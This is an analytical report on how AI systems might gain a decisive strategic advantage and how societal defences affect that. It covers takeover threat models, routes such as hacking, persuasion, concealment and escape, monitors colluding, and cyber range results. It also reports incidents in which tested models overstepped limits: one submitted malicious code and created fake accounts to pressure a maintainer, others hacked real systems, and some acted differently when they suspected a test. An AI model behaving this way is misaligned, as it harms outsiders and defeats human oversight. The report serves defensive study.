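# Routes to decisive strategic advantage by AI systems, and how societal defences affect them

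## What is a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a position so strong that its holder could take control of the world and nobody else could prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems that would far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking. Since then, writers on AI safety have mostly used the term when discussing the fear that developers will build a system with goals they did not intend, and that nobody will be able to stop it from pursuing them.

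Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, some find even human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Bostrom's definition

An AI system has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom, quoted in Carlsmith 2025).

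A decisive strategic advantage is relative to what everyone else can do. The EA Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether an AI system has such an advantage therefore depends partly on the world's defences, and the same system could have one over a badly defended world but not over a well defended one. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) makes this point about biological weapons, where how much offensive ability would be dangerous depends on how good the defences are.

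The phrase "technological and other" can include money, allies or a position inside an institution. It also means that the system need not be superhuman at everything. Sotala calls the abilities that a takeover would require "crucial capabilities", and argues that a system with only those would be as worrying as a full superintelligence.

The phrase "sufficient to enable" refers to what a system could do, whether or not it does it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes whether an AI project gains a decisive advantage from whether it then uses that advantage to form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. One reader of the summary suggested that the United States had such an advantage just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs,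 but declined to act on it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. People can therefore disagree about whether an advantage was decisive, even with hindsight.

"Complete world domination" is a very demanding standard. According to the EA Forum page, it may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

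According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, whether a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far it is ahead of the others, and the leaders of past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. Whether such a lead is enough depends heavily on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes a decade, a rival six months behind has nearly the same abilities as the leader, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before the rival begins.

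The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, doubted that the gap would grow so large. New technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that dominating the world doesn't require half its output, since outmatching the main armies might be enough. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The exchange dates from 2014 and the budget is illustrative, but anyone who expects a decisive advantage still has to explain why AI would spread differently from other technologies.

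Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that a fast takeoff would give the first superintelligent system a decisive strategic advantage. By the time that system arrived, somewhat weaker AI systems would already have changed the world, in part by improving the security and monitoring around their successor. Competing projects would also be advancing quickly.

### Catastrophe without domination

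Suppose an AI system launches an attack that destroys most of human civilisation and the system itself. On Bostrom's definition, the system never had a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody has dominated the world. The attack is equally bad for the people it kills whether or not the system meets that definition.

Sotala introduced the weaker term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter in which Sotala develops the idea, describes many separate ways for things to go wrong, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

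The weaker term matters because a system might act before it could win outright. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so it may do better to act now, even with a slim chance of success. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many escaped systems behave this way, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such a disaster could also weaken institutions so badly that the next out-of-control system meets less resistance.

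Defences that rule out domination may therefore still allow a major strategic advantage. For example, a society that is impossible to conquer could still lose a hundred million people while resisting an attack.

### Who could hold the advantage

Bostrom's definition refers to a single AI system. The literature also applies the term to several AI systems acting together, and to states or small groups of people who use AI as a tool.

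Much of the recent policy debate is about states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with powerful AI might reassure others, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one school of thought in which a lead of only months could become lasting military superiority, even over nuclear-armed countries.

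*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that a decisive advantage may depend on having AI several levels ahead of everyone else's. People who favour a race seem to assume that, once AI reaches some level, being one level ahead is enough. A rival who can steal the leader's model will never be several levels behind. The objection is aimed at states, but it also applies to AI systems, since the best system in a closely matched group has no obvious path to domination on its own.

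The rest of this report covers AI systems that would hold the advantage themselves, alone or together. A state with obedient AI is also a serious danger, but a different one, because the AI is doing what its owners want and the remedies are mostly diplomacy and deterrence.

Several AI systems can jointly hold a decisive strategic advantage only if they act together. Grace observes that all the copies of one AI program might together be more capable than humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different owners are using them for different purposes, as happens with most technologies.

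### Global vulnerability conditions

Carlsmith treats one all-powerful system as the extreme case of a broader category, which he calls "global vulnerability conditions". Humanity is in such a condition when it stays in power only because its efforts to restrict AI systems' options are working, because the systems do not seek power despite having a real chance of getting it, or because of some mixture of the two. The condition can hold before anything has gone wrong, for example when strict security is all that keeps a system from escaping and perhaps taking over.

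"Global" refers to the stakes. In Carlsmith's example of a merely local vulnerability, a system could manipulate its own training to preserve its goals but could not escape or take over anything, so people would have time to fix the problem. Under a global vulnerability, the same sort of failure has a non-trivial chance of being irrecoverable. The worst position is one where the developers know that the system could break through their security and are relying on it not to want to.

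A takeover attempt is an AI system's deliberate action to gain lasting power over people against their wishes. Carlsmith calls takeover easy when an attempt would very probably succeed. The classic arguments about AI risk tend to assume that takeover is easy, and often that many paths to it are open, which is somewhat stronger than Bostrom's definition. A system that could take over easily has little reason to weigh the consequences of failure. When success is uncertain, those consequences matter, and so does the compliant option, which is the system's best course that does not involve seeking power against people's wishes. In Carlsmith's comparison, someone might be able to rob the local drug store and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether they try.

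The number of AI systems involved also matters. Carlsmith counts each copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, as a separate AI system. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals than different models are, though each copy might still aim to gain power for itself. To act together, AI systems need a way to coordinate and a reason to do so, either shared goals or a bargain that gives each a smaller share of power. A coordinated attempt can be very hard to notice. For example, an AI system assigned to monitor another could approve behaviour that it recognises as dangerous.

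People could also lose power to AI systems that never cooperate. Suppose one company's model escapes its restrictions, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that model independently does the same. Both models would have to go wrong within the same period, because a long interval would give people time to deal with one before facing the other. But companies that train their models in similar ways may well produce similar faults.

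Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that people can avoid giving any single AI system a decisive advantage, but this hope depends on other powerful AI systems doing much of the guarding. People would then be vulnerable to those systems, so Carlsmith expects the broader kind of vulnerability to be much harder to avoid. This conclusion is weaker if something else can do the guarding, such as AI tools that pursue no long-term aims or technology whose workings people can verify for themselves. How much of the guarding these could take over is an open question.

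### Losing control and getting it back

Governments and official bodies more often speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems anymore, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It focuses on active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, as distinct from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose control of it. Active loss of control would require an AI system to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

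The propensity could come from human instructions, but the more common concern is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Goal" here means a pattern of behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

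The wording about recovery is recent. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", which does not separate cases where recovery is difficult from those where it is impossible. There is still no agreed definition of loss of control, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that existing definitions differ even on whether it can be reversed. They proposed three degrees: "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

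For defence, it matters most whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds its framework on this distinction. If recovery is possible at all, people need a plan for carrying it out; otherwise, all the useful work has to be done beforehand. That earlier work can also make recovery possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, an AI system may be impossible to stop if nobody can cut off its power, but only extremely costly to stop if it runs on a grid with physical shutdown controls in human hands. In Bostrom's terms, the system has a decisive advantage in the first case but not in the second. Gruetzemacher supports this with reasoning from security engineering, but nobody has tested it against such a system.

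Work on societal defences is called hardening or resilience. Hardening means securing particular systems in advance so that attacks on them are less likely to succeed. Resilience is a society's broader ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm done by or through AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) emphasises recovery, on the grounds that every complex system has failures and what matters is whether it can absorb them, reset and rebuild. For resilience, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2026 safety report lists stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats.

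Containment means stopping an AI system from operating or spreading after people have lost control of it. This may involve shutting down data centres, networks or even electricity, so how much containment a society can survive depends partly on its resilience. Replacement happens while people are still in control, when developers retire or retrain an AI system and a successor with different goals takes its place. A misaligned system would then lose any chance it had of gaining power. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that knows it will be replaced might take large risks, even after defenders have removed the easiest paths to power.

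## Which routes do writers describe, and how do they fit together?

A route is a kind of action by which an AI system might gain a decisive or major strategic advantage, such as cyber intrusion or persuasion. The value of closing one route depends on how many others stay open and on what the routes have in common. Five accounts published between 2014 and 2025 cover most of the routes that writers discuss. The writers largely agree on what the routes are, but agree much less on how capable an AI system would have to be to use them and on what people would do in the meantime.

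*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives three reasons why AI systems that seek power might get it. The systems might be far more capable than people, there might be a great many of them working together, or people might hand power to them because they are useful. The five accounts combine these reasons but differ in how much they rely on each.

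### Greater ability

Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* relies mostly on the AI system's abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in Katja Grace's series on the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help a system take control of the world. Four of them correspond to routes: hacking, social manipulation, economic productivity, and technology research, which could supply weapons. The other two, strategic planning and improving its own intelligence, would help with all four. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. But a system would not need all six at the start, because one that was good enough at AI research could give itself the others.

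In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that gets better at improving itself until it drives its own progress and its intelligence grows explosively. It then makes a long-term plan in secret while appearing friendly, and escapes human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. People have little chance to respond because the system is already too strong by the time they notice anything wrong.

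The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. One of Grace's readers suggested that human power comes largely from knowledge accumulated over generations. This is only partly reassuring, because developers now train AI systems on a large part of that knowledge.

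Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also relies on an AI's superior ability. The middle part of the book is a story about a superintelligent AI called Sable. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable explores many ways of gaining power, then releases a virus that makes people ill, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The plan combines a weapon with dependence, because the disaster makes people rely on the AI even more. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version of the story, says that AI systems lack several of Sable's abilities today but could plausibly gain them within a few years.

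### Greater numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without superintelligence. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and assumes that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first one could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware. The number of copies is very sensitive to the estimates of computing power, which come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A system that needed a lot of computing power for every task would start with far fewer copies.

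The copies could use most of the routes Bostrom describes. They could make money by trading, break into computer systems, recruit human allies and develop weapons. They would also have to cooperate with each other against people, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument.

Karnofsky says a takeover would be harder because most of the AI systems' servers would be in a few places that people could shut down or attack. The systems would therefore need some computers that were safe from shutdown, and would probably need human allies and a good deal of concealment to get them.

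Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and to continue despite scattered incidents. There would probably be warning signs, but civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. Rival companies and governments each having their own AI would not help much if all the systems were willing to cooperate against people. Karnofsky does not think running only a few AI systems would be safer either, because one that copied itself would face little competition for computers.

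### Power that people hand over

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) covers the widest range of routes. It describes three ways in which AI might gain power too fast for people to react. Someone might discover an efficient algorithm when powerful hardware was already abundant, AI systems might design faster and faster hardware, or they might design more and more intelligent successors. Power might also shift gradually, as businesses automate one task after another to save money until AI systems run large parts of society. The fast and gradual routes can combine, because an AI system that had slowly acquired a lot of power could still find a way to make itself much more capable.

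In the 2018 work, Sotala adds that an AI system might not need to escape. Its owners could release it to make money, because they trusted it, or because they were desperate. It might even be officially limited to giving advice, in a company where the advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. These scenarios don't require superintelligence. Sotala points out that a person with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal, so the right position can make up for a lack of ability. In the gradual scenario, people know that letting AI run things is risky, but they continue because it works well and is profitable.

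The most detailed story of this kind is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. Its safety team finds evidence that a system called Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

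Agent-5 gains influence by giving officials excellent advice and by ordinary lobbying. It could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. It convinces American commanders that they need AI-run weapons to resist China, while Chinese AI systems make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a single successor, which secretly serves their goals. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

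The story in AI 2027 depends on superintelligence, mainly because science and industry advance so quickly in it. But Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5, the story's AI, were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The routes in this story are stages of a single plan. The AI uses persuasion to gain a place in government, the government gives it factories and weapons, and it can do without people only once it has those.

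### Many routes or one long chain?

Critics of such stories object that each one requires a whole series of events to happen. For example, an AI system might have to escape and become powerful enough to take over, all before anyone noticed. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 3% chance.

Sotala accepts this as a criticism of the standard story, whose many "burdensome details" each make it less likely to come true. But Sotala argues that blocking one pathway is not enough to keep AI systems under control, because many others could also end in catastrophe.

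The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* puts the disagreement in terms of probability. A disaster that requires several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Carlsmith models the risk from power-seeking AI as a set of conditions that must all hold. Real disasters can mix the two patterns, for example when either A and B together or C alone would be enough.

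The chain objection is right about any single story. The exact events of *AI 2027* are very unlikely, and the scenario itself presents them as one of many possible futures. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise stress that they are not predicting Sable's particular plan. Some critics, in an essay partly reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, fault Yudkowsky and Soares for offering vague theory, parables and fiction instead of evidence. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says their book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. A story can make an outcome easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is.

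Sotala's reply also has limits, because many of the stories share steps. The 2018 scenarios combine various sources of capability with various ways of gaining autonomy. There are many combinations, but in every one the AI system still has to be capable, be free to act, and have goals that conflict with people's. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that there are many routes to capability in particular. It lists advantages such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which might let AI quickly outperform people. If this is right, some system is more likely to be capable enough, but the other steps are no easier.

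So both sides are partly right. A takeover is probably best thought of as a series of steps, some of which can be completed in several ways.

### What defenders gain by closing a route

Suppose an AI system can try four routes, each with an independent 20% chance of success. (These figures are invented.) The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one works is 59%. Closing one route completely lowers this to 49%, while halving the chance of success on all four lowers it to 34%.

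Now suppose that all four routes also require a shared step, such as getting enough computing power, which succeeds half the time. Each route has its 20% chance only if the shared step succeeds, so the chance that at least one route works is half of 59%, or about 30%. If defenders cut the shared step's chance of success to 10%, the total drops to about 6%, without closing any of the routes.

| What defenders do | Chance of takeover with no shared step | Chance with a shared step that starts at 50% |
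|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 30% |
| Close one route | 49% | 24% |
| Halve the chance on all four routes | 34% | 17% |
| Halve the chance on the shared step | – | 15% |
| Cut the shared step to 10% | – | 6% |

Going from 50% to 10% is a large improvement, and might take far more effort than closing a single route. But for improvements of equal size, the shared step is still the better target, since halving the chance of success there does slightly more than halving it on all four routes. Defences therefore tend to help most when they protect something every route needs. In the five accounts, the most likely candidates are computing power, secrecy and human help.

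Computing power is the most general of these, because every AI system needs hardware to run on. The systems Karnofsky describes need servers that people can't shut down, and Agent-5 delays its coup because people could still cut it off.

Secrecy matters a great deal in Bostrom's scenario, where the AI prepares its plan covertly, but much less in Sotala's gradual scenario, where people can see the danger and accept it. Even when an AI system needs secrecy, detecting it is not enough unless people also act on what they find. In *AI 2027*, the safety team catches Agent-4, but the committee keeps using it.

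AI systems may need less human help over time. Agent-5 depends on officials to give it authority and on workers to build its factories, but its successor has enough robots to manage without them. A defence that relies on people refusing to cooperate would have to work before AI systems reach that point.

If the routes are not independent, the chance that at least one works could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, even with each route still at 20%. It is 20% if all four succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the AI system is more capable than defenders realise. Closing one route would then leave the overall chance unchanged, because whenever that route would have worked, so would the other three.

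Whether the routes are independent also matters less if the system gets only one attempt. Four routes give it a 59% chance of success only if it can try them all. If people would contain it after its first failure, it has to pick one route, and its chance is 20%. Here too, closing one route makes no difference, because the system can pick another that is just as good, but halving its chance on every route halves its overall chance. So alert defenders who can respond to a failed attempt help a lot, even if they can't close any route in advance.

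One route can also make another easier. For example, money from trading could pay for computing power, and stolen information could make persuasion easier. Where this happens, closing one route also makes others harder, so the gain from closing it is larger than the table shows.

Measures against one scenario may make another more likely, according to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that compares ways AI could go wrong. For example, restricting the most advanced AI to governments and trusted organisations could reduce some risks but also concentrate power. A misaligned system restricted in this way might have fewer routes to escape but more influence within the institutions that have it.

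### Routes that nobody has listed

A superintelligence might also find routes that nobody has thought of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They described specific steps anyway, because a story that only said the AI would find a way to win would have lost much of its value.

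The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues interpret his question as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that being hard to conceive of does not make a danger improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, but biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

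This is a good reason not to treat any list of routes as complete. Closing every listed route would not eliminate the chance of a takeover, and an estimate that counts only known routes may be too low. But it does not follow that an unlisted route exists, or that it would be likely to work. The comparison with gorillas depends on a superintelligence having the same kind of advantage over people as people have over gorillas, which Davis doubts. In chess, the starting position matters as well as skill, and the best player in the world will lose to an ordinary one after starting with too few pieces.

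There may also be limits to how much intelligence can achieve. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) discusses one possible limit, the difficulty of predicting complicated systems such as human societies. Complexity and noise grow exponentially the further ahead one looks, so even a superhuman intelligence might not predict events much better than people do. But even if there is a limit, people may be far from it. Physical limits would also apply to a superintelligence. The claim about unlisted routes is much weaker for systems of roughly human ability, such as Karnofsky's, because people can more easily anticipate what those would try.

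Unlisted routes strengthen the case for defending shared requirements. Suppose an unlisted fifth route, also with a 20% chance, joins the four in the example. Without a shared step, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises from 59% to 67%. If all five routes need a shared step, and defenders have cut the chance of completing it to 10%, the total rises only from 6% to 7%. Defending the shared step helps against the unlisted route only if that route needs the step too. A new route would almost certainly need computing power, but it might well not need human help.

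Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about this. They expect that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running, and conclude that people could stop it only before it reached that level. On their view, defences have to work against the weaker AI systems that come first.

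## How far could cyber intrusion take an AI system?

Cyber intrusion means entering computer systems without permission. Writers on AI takeover see it mostly as a way to get what the other routes require. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says an AI system could use hacking to take over computing power across the internet, escape confinement, steal money, and hijack infrastructure or military robots. Intrusion could also provide information, such as private messages that would help the system persuade or blackmail the people who wrote them. Computing power probably matters most, since every route depends on it.

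### From access to control

Access to a company's network can let an intruder read files or switch off machines. Lasting control is harder, because the intruder has to keep using the network after its owners notice something is wrong. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a review from Georgetown University, points out that defenders can remove an intruder, cut its connections or shut down the machines. An intruder who wants to stay may therefore have to break in repeatedly. If it had a 90% chance of going unnoticed in any given month (an invented figure), its chance of going unnoticed for a year would be 0.9¹², or about 28%.

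Stolen computing power has the same weakness. An intruder has to use its victim's machines or exchange data with machines elsewhere, and Lohn notes that either can alert the defenders. This may restrict attackers to small models that need little memory and processing. An AI system that needs a data centre would be hard to keep running on other people's computers for long, at least where the owners monitor them.

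Physical systems are usually easier to stop than to run. An attacker might cause a blackout by breaking into a power company's network, but running the grid takes engineers, fuel and spare parts. The engineers can refuse to cooperate, and in many places they can still operate equipment by hand. Lohn observes that although people are often the weak point in an organisation's security, hackers can't control them directly.

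Many experts also argue that cyberattacks have so far had small, reversible effects. Lohn cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where hacking played a fairly limited role, perhaps because the hackers had too little time to prepare. But humans carried out these attacks, and states that fear retaliation have reasons to hold back.

An AI system might benefit from being able to break a power grid even if it couldn't run one. It could threaten blackouts, or use them to weaken resistance to something else. Intrusion alone therefore looks more like a path to a major strategic advantage than to a decisive one. This could change if companies replace grid engineers with robots that take instructions over a network, because whoever controls the network could then also do the physical work.

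### How good AI systems are at intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average. A later version completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first model to beat a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

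AISI's earlier ranges contained weaknesses for the models to find, but its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building the range with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the part where the research takes place.

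On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed on a cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models worked without human help, forming and testing hypotheses and building some of their own tools. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

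*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion. One standard protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. Other conditions made intrusion harder, as the simulated company had no employees to deceive and no neglected old equipment. AISI also thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

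The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on evasion tasks it scored 52%, up from 51%. A model can therefore become much better at breaking in without becoming much better at avoiding detection, which it would need to do to keep its access.

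Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's conclusion that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion than the first. The testers may also mean different things by "hardened", since Zero Energy was well designed but had one protection turned off and a setup error.

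Epoch AI, a research group, had reached a more mixed conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Its review of the public evidence found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Later evidence makes that gain more likely. In November, Geller reported in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) that AI had found many flaws in internet-connected devices, including some that matter for critical infrastructure.

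### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted.

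AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When AISI asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so failure to recognise the harm does not fully explain the attacks. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a situation they believed was real.

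Other developers have had similar problems. OpenAI models hacked another company on their own that same month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly using basic methods. GPT-6 Astra also tried to attack software maintainers in testing, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

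These models were working on security tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence that an AI system would seek lasting power, but better evidence that a model may attack people outside its task when it has the ability and opportunity. The July incident also combined intrusion with social pressure, two routes that writers usually treat separately.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. After considering how AI might change each one, Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

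| Argument | How AI might affect it, according to Lohn |
|---|---|
| **For defenders** | |
| They design the network | Small organisations could secure their systems as well as large ones do, but the best attackers might still get in |
| They can limit the damage | AI could identify unacceptable risks, but replacing people with AI could remove a fallback |
| They can watch their own networks | AI can examine more data, but attackers may be able to deceive it |
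| They can supply their own computing power | Defenders can often run larger models than intruders can |
| Attackers must get past every defence | The effect depends on whether AI speeds up detection more than attack |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders can share what their AI finds, but AI also adds attackers |
| Attacks take time | AI could shorten them, though one slow stage still delays the rest |
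| Attacks risk retaliation | Attackers might trust AI with riskier attacks, and AI might misjudge how people will react |
| Attacks are illegitimate | AI probably has little direct effect |
| **For attackers** | |
| They need only one success | If AI allows more attempts, defenders have to stop a larger share of them |
| They choose the target | AI could create more software to attack, but also leave fewer easy targets |
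| They choose the moment | AI could exploit openings faster, but might help defenders close them even more |
| They choose the goal | AI could pick a goal after getting in, and would understand unfamiliar systems |
| Targets are easy to find | AI may help defenders find attackers, who are usually better hidden |
| Defenders must keep systems running | AI could test repairs, but owners will still tolerate only so many interruptions |
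| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Fast progress helps attackers while defenders wait for approval |
| Defenders repeat the same weaknesses | AI that writes more of the world's code could repeat its mistakes more widely |
| Many systems depend on one component | AI could make systems more complex, but also find the dependencies |

Several of these predictions depend on how capable AI becomes. In 2025, Lohn thought AI was often too unreliable to work alone, whereas an "expert" AI could choose and carry out a course of action from a general instruction. The models that beat Zero Energy did this, at least on that network, so what Lohn wrote about expert attackers now applies to existing systems.

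The Zero Energy result most clearly weakens the argument that attacks take time. Lohn discussed AI reducing an intrusion from months to weeks or days, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than one day. The advantage defenders get from designing the network also looks smaller, because Zero Energy's designers followed many recommended practices and the models still got in. But nobody was monitoring the network, so the test provides little evidence about how much monitoring helps defenders. It also didn't measure whether a company could have limited the damage and recovered.

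A typical run costs $168, so an attacker can afford many attempts, which strengthens the argument that one success is enough. Lohn imagines a defender who finds and repairs a million weaknesses and an attacker who finds only a thousand. The attacker still wins if the defender missed one of those thousand. If the defender had an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one (another invented figure), the attacker would have about a 63% chance of having found at least one that the defender missed. But if the defender's AI finds everything that the attacker's AI can find, the attacker has no chance. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the two AIs overlook the same weaknesses.

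A single intrusion might be enough to steal a file, but an AI system trying to take over the world would have to break into many networks and keep its hold on enough of them. Being discovered in one could alert the defenders of all the others. The system also could not pick only easy targets if its plan depended on particular ones, such as the data centres it needed to run on. Defenders are therefore better placed against an attempted takeover than against ordinary crime.

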